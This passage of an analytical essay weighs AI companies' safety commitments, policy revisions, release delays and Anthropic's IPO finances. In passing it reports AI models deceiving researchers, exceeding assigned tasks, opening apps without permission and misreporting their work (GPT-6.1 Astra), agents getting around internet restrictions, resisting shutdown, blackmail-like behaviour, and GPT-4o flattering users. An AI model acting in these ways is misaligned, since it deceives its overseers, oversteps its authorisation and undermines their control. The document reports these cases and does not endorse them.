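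The timing is harder to defend, because the 2023 promise was due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, not when it released one, and training may have been well under way by the end of March. Outsiders would need the training dates to tell whether Anthropic withdrew the promise before or after it was due. Anthropic could also argue that the promise never came due, because it never established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and adopted them as a precaution. The fairest verdict is that Anthropic fulfilled part of the promise and then withdrew it at a suspicious time.

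### The pause commitment

The best-known change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023, Anthropic had told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this commitment was perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
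|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". |
| Dangerous models from rivals | Their existence "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous too. | Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. |

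The new policy still includes two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

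Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which the race models predict the strongest temptation to cut precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4) adds that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing". Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken that promise, because the company could briefly consider a pause and then continue.

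Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The higher safety levels might also require measures that no company could take alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

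Ambiguous test results are a poor reason to drop a pause commitment. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it can treat the model as dangerous, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The prospect that some safeguards would be impossible is an even weaker reason, because Anthropic had promised to pause whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe.

Competition is a better reason, since a company that pauses alone may achieve little. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it wrote then that their dangerous models wouldn't excuse its own. It later learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. That makes a unilateral pause less useful, because one of its main benefits would have been to prompt rules for everyone.

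In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The first policy said that Anthropic would make corrections as it learned. But Anthropic bears much of the responsibility for the impression, because it had promoted the pause as a leading feature of that policy and had refused to take rivals' models into account when judging its own.

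### The other developers

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

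OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" a pause. If OpenAI lowered a requirement because of a rival and said nothing, it would clearly have broken its promise. The other conditions are weaker because OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind had attached a similar condition to its safeguards in February 2025. When the company later removed the names of its safety review councils from its framework, outsiders also had less to check.

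Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the AI Safety Index's reviewers called the retreat from pause promises at all three companies and Meta "moving the goalposts". But weakening a promise is very different from eliminating it, so comparing the four companies requires reading the old and new wording of each policy.

Meta has also changed its position in what may be a safer direction. Zuckerberg has grown more cautious about publishing model weights, and keeping weights private is safer if a model has dangerous abilities. Counting every reversal as a broken promise would hold this change against the company.

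Google DeepMind and OpenAI both made their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic attracted more criticism because its promise was better known. This is partly fair, since people may have joined or supported Anthropic partly because of that promise. But critics who object only to Anthropic's change teach other companies that making no promises is safer.

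### Learning and erosion

A safety policy needs revision as models change, or its rules will eventually apply only to models that nobody uses. A revision is a bad sign, however, if the company has simply dropped commitments that became inconvenient. Outsiders can't know the motives behind a revision, but they can check whether the company announced it plainly, whether it came before the old promise began to constrain the company, and whether it loosened only the burdensome commitments.

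| Revision | Announced plainly? | Before the promise began to bind? | Loosened only what was costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.0, October 2024 | Yes | No, for the requirements it had missed | No |
| Anthropic's version 2.1, March 2025 | Partly | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with conditions |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, by eight days | Yes |
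| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Yes | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Mostly |

A company that has learned something can usually explain what it learned. Anthropic did this well for version 3.0 of its policy, publishing a post that described where its original theory had failed. It did worse with version 2.1. Anthropic stated in the policy's changelog that it was dropping the promise to define the next level, but on its web page of updates it called the changes "minor" and mentioned only the weaker commitment that replaced the promise.

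When a company changes a rule long before it applies, it is probably trying to improve the rule, but a last-minute change may be meant to suit its next product. Version 2.2 looks bad on this test because it weakened the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release of Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied that standard. The standard had never required protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and anyone else a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have reached that conclusion months earlier.

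Version 2.0 came after Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements. After the late round of tests mentioned in the opening section, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It was also supposed to leave a sixfold margin so that its tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous, but it found that it couldn't estimate such a margin reliably and replaced the rule with a more general one. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing and that the science wasn't ready for precise margins. Both explanations may be true, but a company that relaxes each requirement it fails to meet will improve its compliance record without necessarily improving its safety practices.

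Anthropic says it wrote version 3.0 before it faced the problem the revision was meant to solve, which is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. But that problem was already close. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

The most revealing of the three tests is whether revisions ever require more of the company, because a company that was really learning would sometimes find that it needed to do more. Some of Anthropic's revisions have done this. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could speed up AI development, and version 2.1 added one for models that could help state weapons programmes. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports and outside reviews, and version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and gave it a say in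 who conducts it.

Since May 2025, however, Anthropic has mostly weakened the rules that could stop or delay a model and strengthened its duties to explain itself. It has also weakened one of its promises about openness. In version 3.0 Anthropic promised complete risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance. By version 3.4 it was promising complete reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. Reports and reviews can expose a bad decision, but they burden the company much less than a delay would, so they are weaker evidence that it would put safety first.

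Some people predicted this pattern. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete's author in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work only until companies approached human-level AI, when competition would override it. In 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Transformer that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very risky within a few years. She thought they wouldn't have time to prepare adequate safeguards. Predictions deserve more weight than explanations offered afterwards. But Anthropic's explanation, that the hardest requirements turned out to be impractical, fits what happened almost as well.

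### Goals in place of commitments

Anthropic now sets out many of its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. This constrains the company much less than a promise to pause would.

But a non-binding goal can be easier to check than a binding promise. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method of getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the goal included a report comparing the two. When Anthropic announced that it had succeeded, it named the bounties it had used for the comparison and gave their dates. Outsiders still had to trust Anthropic's grading, but they knew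 what it claimed to have done. Other goals were less demanding. Anthropic met one just by launching some ambitious security research projects, then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

### What a fair count would need

Critics often compile long lists of a company's broken promises. A common objection is that they choose examples to damage trust in the company, mix established facts with their own inferences, and don't compare the company with others or with any clear standard. Leaders sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a list of contradictions doesn't distinguish those cases from deception.

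A list of only broken promises can mislead readers. Suppose one company has made 50 checkable promises and broken five, while another has made ten and broken three. The first has broken 10% of its promises and the second 30%, but the list makes the first look worse. If only 15 of the first company's promises have fallen due, and all ten of the second's have, the rates become 33% and 30%, and the first company is slightly worse. Comparing the companies therefore requires knowing how many promises have fallen due, which lists of broken promises almost never include.

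The people who compile these lists can reasonably reply that a false promise is still false even if the company kept 40 others. Someone deciding whether to rely on a promise that is hard to keep should care more about how the company treated similar promises than about its average record. Defenders of a company also sometimes say they know things that would put its conduct in a better light but can't share them, and outsiders can't give that claim much weight.

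A fair count would start with all the checkable promises that several companies had made by a certain date, including the dull ones. Before looking at the outcomes, researchers would record what would count as breaking each promise, when it would fall due and how much the company would have to give up to keep it. They would then sort the promises into kept, broken, withdrawn, not yet due and impossible to judge, and let the companies respond. They would report the promises that required the most sacrifice separately, because otherwise a company could offset a dropped pause commitment in the count by publishing a few documents on time.

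Wang and colleagues' study does part of this. It covers 16 companies, includes successes as well as failures, and lets readers inspect each score. But it gives every indicator equal weight and counts missing evidence as failure. It also relies on companies' own statements, so a company could get credit for practices it falsely claimed to follow. Applying the same approach to safety frameworks would be harder because companies keep rewriting them. Anthropic's framework went through five versions between February and July 2026, so researchers would have to track each promise across versions to avoid missing any that companies dropped without saying so.

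## Release and pause decisions

A developer's decisions to release, restrict, delay or abandon models are evidence of its priorities, even if it never promised anything. Sometimes it has to choose between safety and money, and outsiders can see which it picks. The choice is most informative when the developer gives up money that a company less concerned with safety would be unlikely to give up.

Companies also hold models back for business reasons. In 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of that generation, by the end of the year, then quietly removed the date. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations, neither about safety. Some reporters wrote that large training runs had produced disappointing results at all the leading developers. SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had performed well, but that Anthropic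 had used it to improve the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output from its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Once Sonnet could do most of the same work, few customers would have paid for a new Opus. If Anthropic had said it was holding the model back as a safety precaution, outsiders would have struggled to contradict it.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

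Anthropic's first notable delay was its decision to hold back the original Claude, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said this delayed the release by roughly six months, because the company wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. He thinks Anthropic arguably passed up the chance to have ChatGPT's success itself. But nobody knew how much the public wanted a chatbot until ChatGPT appeared, so the sacrifice looks larger now than it did then, and only the loss a company expects when it makes a decision is evidence of its motive.

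Several people came away from conversations with Amodei believing that this kind of restraint was company policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that Anthropic had committed itself not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, thought Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, reportedly thought so too. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier.

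Some Anthropic employees have replied that this was only a description of the company's priorities at the time, never an explicit commitment. The conversations were private, so there is no agreed wording to compare with what Anthropic did. The public record doesn't show whether the investors misunderstood Amodei, he later changed his mind, or he chose words that reassured them without binding him. Even the innocent explanations reflect poorly on Anthropic, because a company that raises money partly on its reputation for caution should make sure investors know which of its practices it has committed to keeping.

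Branwen noted that Anthropic's early releases fitted the policy he had heard about, since Claude 2 was much weaker than GPT-4. That is almost no evidence of restraint, because Anthropic may not have had a better model to release. By March 2024, staying second would have been expensive, and Anthropic didn't do it. This somewhat favours the commercial explanation, although the race to the top also gave Anthropic a reason to lead.

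### Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced that they were too dangerous to release to the public because they were so good at finding security flaws. Amodei has said that Mythos found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more inside private companies. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected partners working on defence, then released the models generally in June, after building stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

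In his reply to Calvin, Amodei called an immediate release of Mythos "much more economically rational", but there are at least three possible commercial explanations for the delay. Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to offer a large new model to everyone, because its revenue grew in early 2026 at an annualised rate of about 80-fold, far faster than it had planned for. It may have wanted the publicity from having a model seen as too dangerous to release. Or it may have feared lawsuits and new regulation if criminals used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks.

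A shortage of computing power explains the delay less well than it seems to. A company short of capacity and interested only in profit would have raised the price and sold access to the highest bidders, but Anthropic says it chose partners for their role in cyberdefence. Publicity also seems unlikely to have been worth several months of lost sales. Fear of the consequences is harder to rule out, because any large company would have worried about a wave of attacks traced back to its product. The delay is still some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, mainly because it lasted about four months while Anthropic believed it was ahead.

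### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI's theory of iterative deployment predicts that releases will reveal faults that testing missed. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was a good test of this. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In its review, OpenAI wrote that its usual tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

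Iterative deployment worked here, in that the release exposed the problem within days and OpenAI could undo it. But OpenAI's own testers had already noticed something was wrong, so it could have learned much of this without releasing the update. Sycophancy is also an unusually easy fault to learn from, because huge numbers of people can see it and withdrawing the model stops it. If a model helped someone build a weapon, its developer might not find out until withdrawing the model could no longer prevent the harm. The episode is modest evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because the company gave more weight to signs that users liked the model, which are close to a measure of commercial success, than to a vague warning from experts.

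OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra much more cautiously. On 7 August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

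These restrictions are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because the company probably gave up little by adopting them. It could still sell Astra for almost every other kind of work, and a purely commercial company would also have hesitated to give strangers a tool for breaking into well-protected systems. Anthropic gave up more by keeping Mythos from most customers altogether. OpenAI's approach also relies more on the model's refusals, since anyone who gets around them can use its dangerous abilities.

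ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen said on 12 September that OpenAI should remove Astra from public use unless it could guarantee the model's safety and monitor it effectively. OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, a month after it discovered the Hugging Face breach, it said that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's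 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Pauses like these are expensive because chips stand idle or do less valuable work while rivals continue. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution after the breach, since it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed going public. Its decision to cut off internet access before resuming is more informative than the pause. The change makes training less convenient and directly addresses how the agents escaped, which suggests that OpenAI used at least some of the time to fix a problem.

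Between the second pause and the return to training, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the *New York Times*. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

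These safety problems are also defects that customers would complain about. A business doesn't want an assistant that opens applications without permission and then misreports what it did. OpenAI would therefore have had a good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even if nobody there worried about losing control of AI.

OpenAI also turned out to give up less than the word "cancelled" suggests. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra, and they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI may have expected to lose more, because it may not have known in September that it would have a replacement so soon. Overall, the decision is only slight evidence for the safety explanation.

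### Meta's Muse

Meta's delay of its Muse model is even weaker evidence. On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed the model over safety and security concerns, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The delay helped him argue that companies can decide for themselves when to wait, which suits Meta commercially. Meta also earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a late model costs it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Its stated reasons may well have been sincere, but a company with no particular interest in safety could have made the same decision and given the same reasons.

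### Anthropic's postponed training run

The most recent case is unusual because it concerns when to start pretraining, the initial stage of training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay of at least six weeks to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. He wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

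At the same time, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of one while testing continued.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of progress would be like losing about twelve weeks in 2025. The actual loss is probably less, since Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and it may start pretraining in January with better methods. Its existing products also stay on sale (Rojas,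 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so any loss of revenue will come later.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. It also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The releases are consistent with Amodei's September essay, which specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But they suggest that Anthropic chose a form of restraint that wouldn't interrupt its current sales.

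There is better evidence that the delay is real. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay for publicity a month later. But by the blog's account, the reason Anthropic gave in the prospectus was protection against theft. Model weights are among its most valuable property, and any company preparing to sell shares would want to protect them. Amodei also cited improving alignment, which points more clearly to safety, but outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks it accounts for.

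A delay is a poor signal of sacrifice if investors reward it. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of such a reward because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. It released Opus 5.5 and its next batch of models 48 days apart. If it trained a frontier model that often, the newest one would be unavailable for capability research about 29% of the time. But researchers could still use older models, and safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety, and that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check.

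### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Calvin and Amodei had argued over this kind of evidence in October, in the exchange described in the opening section. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine items on Calvin's list better: its letter to Congress about the break-ins by Claude, its comment about second place, and its draft bill. He defended the changes to the company's safety policies as necessary flexibility and regarded the rest as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down.

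The table sorts both lists by how much each item helps distinguish a company that puts safety first from one that puts commerce first. The sorting is a judgment, and reasonable people could move some items by a row.

| Value as evidence | Calvin's items | Amodei's items |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly strong | The letter to Congress; the draft bill | Holding back Mythos; strict filters on biology |
| Moderate | Dropping the pause commitment; a weaker framework for legal compliance | Clashing publicly with the Department of War; refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies; supporting California's safety law; giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |
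| Weak | A chip-design team; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy computing spending on AI research; the "second place" comment | Supporting export controls; an essay on government powers; detailed reports and system cards |

Anthropic's biology filters may be the best item on either list, because its competitors provide a comparison. Amodei writes that the filters block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes advertise their own looser filters to win customers. Those rivals also risk lawsuits and bad publicity, yet they chose to block less. Their choices show roughly how much caution commercial incentives alone would produce. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic is more cautious than that and keeps losing business as a result.

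The letter to Congress counts against Anthropic. In it, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as a sign that Claude had misaligned goals. Anthropic's strategy depends on its readiness to warn about dangers, so it should have been especially reluctant to play down a possible warning sign if its priority was safety, whereas commercial motives would have made it eager to do so. Anthropic later walked the statement back, which makes it somewhat less damning, and the staff who wrote it may have believed it.

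Anthropic's draft bill is almost as awkward. Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block releases, but according to Tech Trenches, the draft let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the section on overriding state laws. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people understand a draft bill as a statement of what a company is asking for. The draft isn't conclusive, because a safety-minded company might still propose a modest bill if it thought a stronger one would fail.

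Each item in the middle row has a plausible explanation on either view. Anthropic supported California's law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, and says it argued for a stronger version. But the law mainly requires disclosure, and Anthropic was already disclosing more than most of its competitors. Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies, and Amodei says no other frontier developer does this. But the refusal is better evidence of his views on national security than of his willingness to delay a dangerous model. The same is true of the clash with the Department of War in February 2026, even though he thinks it could have seriously damaged the company. The legal compliance framework, which Calvin criticised for setting no binding rules on internal use, may reflect caution about fines as much as carelessness about safety.

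Anthropic would do most of the weak items on either view. Supporting export controls, for example, fits Amodei's concerns about authoritarian states, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Reports and system cards sometimes embarrass the company, but they also help it attract staff and customers who value openness.

The stronger evidence suggests that Anthropic will make substantial sacrifices for safety if it can decide when they begin and end. It controlled the Mythos delay and the biology filters, and it controls the postponed training run. The draft bill and the end of the pause commitment both protected its freedom to decide. Amodei's November essay is evidence against this interpretation, because in it he calls for a law letting regulators block the training or deployment of inadequately protected models. If Anthropic's lobbyists now promote a bill that strong,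 this interpretation will be much less convincing.

### Why good motives don't show that safeguards work

Even a long record of sacrifices for safety would leave some doubt about a company's motives, because outsiders mostly hear about the decisions that favored safety. When employees propose a delay and are overruled, the company has no reason to announce it. Suppose a company faces 20 serious conflicts between safety and revenue, chooses safety in six, and announces only those six. Its public record would look excellent, although it chose revenue 70% of the time.

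The sacrifices so far have also been temporary, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop permanently. Zvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, but it leaves open what Anthropic would do if it had to give up much more.

None of this shows whether the safeguards work. Anthropic seems to have meant what it said about both Mythos and its biology filters, but both protections failed. It accepted a large cost to keep Mythos from the public, yet Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access on the day the company announced it. The biology filters are also costly, and they had an eleven-month gap.

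Figures on a company's efforts can be equally hard to interpret. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is probably a real improvement, but it also means the systems had at least that many flaws, and it doesn't show how many remain. Likewise, cutting off internet access should stop OpenAI's agents from escaping in the same way again, but it doesn't remove whatever made them try.

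A delay ends when the developer is satisfied, and the developer's standard may be too low. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, sees the decision to withhold Mythos as a reminder that the public relies on the discretion of a few executives. She compares AI developers with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. A drug company that postpones a launch to run another trial may deserve credit for its caution, but people need the trial's results to know whether the drug is safe.

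## Revenue, investors and corporate control

A developer will wait for better test results only if it can afford to and the people in charge choose to. Its accounts and ownership show what a delay would cost and who would decide, but not what they would decide.

Anthropic argues that commercial growth supports safety because revenue pays for research and computing power, and success gives the company more influence over rivals and lawmakers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the listing had strengthened the company's finances and therefore its "resolve to do the right thing". Critics argue that as the company grows, it takes on bills and obligations to investors and staff that it can meet only by growing further, until it no longer seriously considers anything that would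 interrupt growth.

Both accounts predict fast growth, so high revenue does not favor either. If growth serves safety, spending on safety should at least keep pace with spending on capabilities, and the company should use its wealth to absorb the cost of delays. If the pursuit of growth has taken control of the company, safety's share of spending should shrink, fixed costs should outpace revenue, and the company should describe the dangers more mildly to investors than to everyone else.

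### The share offering

The best evidence is Anthropic's prospectus, a document that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. Amendments added third-quarter results on 2 November and set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. On 18 November Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and increased the number on sale from 825 million to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Trading began the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and six business partners, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion,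 or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff.

Each of the seven co-founders sold about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million at the offering price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each kept roughly 240 million shares, including options, worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. They generally can't sell more shares for up to a year, so they would share in the loss if a delay lowered the price during that time.

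### What the revenue pays for

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $693 million for the half, although it made a profit in the second quarter, and it lost $567 million in the third quarter. The $80.7 billion net loss that newspapers reported for the first half is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed the noteholders rose with its valuation.

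By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors, and it still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It therefore didn't need to sell shares in November to survive, and could have turned down investors who objected to its safety policies. This fits the claim that commercial success makes a company more independent.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing power than it has. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, so a chip assigned to safety research could otherwise earn a lot of money.

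Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its research spending goes to safety, the figure that would best distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose safety received 20% of spending on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and 10% a year later. Total spending on that computing power rose from about $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion, so safety's part would have grown from $240 million to $590 million. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had more than doubled its spending on safety, while a critic could point out that safety's share had halved. The share matters more if safety research has to keep up with capabilities. A company could dispute which projects count as safety, but it could publish its definition along with the figure.

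### The computing commitments

News outlets have published very different totals for what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing power, partly because the company left the total blank in its October prospectus. The *Wall Street Journal* counted only cloud agreements and reported about $450 billion. Reuters reported at least $518 billion, based on a September draft that covered six partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch's total of $807 billion included potential spending as well as firm commitments.

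Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the later figure covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run until 2045.

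Only part of the total is money that Anthropic must spend. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the 2 November figure depends on conditions such as regulatory approval, or on agreements that a party can end. Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March. But it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them. The total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028.

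Anthropic's spending commitments are the best financial evidence for capture, because they make sense only if the company keeps growing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the next year. About $448 billion falls due by the end of 2030, while revenue at the same rate would total about $288 billion by then. Anthropic's cash could cover the gap, at least before salaries and other costs, but about as much again would fall due after 2030.

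The commitments make a permanent stop much more expensive, but they don't show that Anthropic has changed its aims, because a company that wanted computing power purely for safety research would also have to order it years ahead. Some of Anthropic's financing also makes stopping more expensive. The company may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom, which supplies chips, to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, relaying *Fortune*, reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would add $1.7 billion a year in interest.

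### What Anthropic tells investors about the dangers

Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A September draft also described models that try to resist shutdown, hide information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers seriously, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and lawyers for a purely commercial developer would want similar wording.

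After a close reading, Zvi complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The prospectus is much milder than Amodei's September warning about AI agents taking over large parts of the internet. The capture account predicts this milder tone, but one would expect a legal document to be more restrained than an essay anyway.

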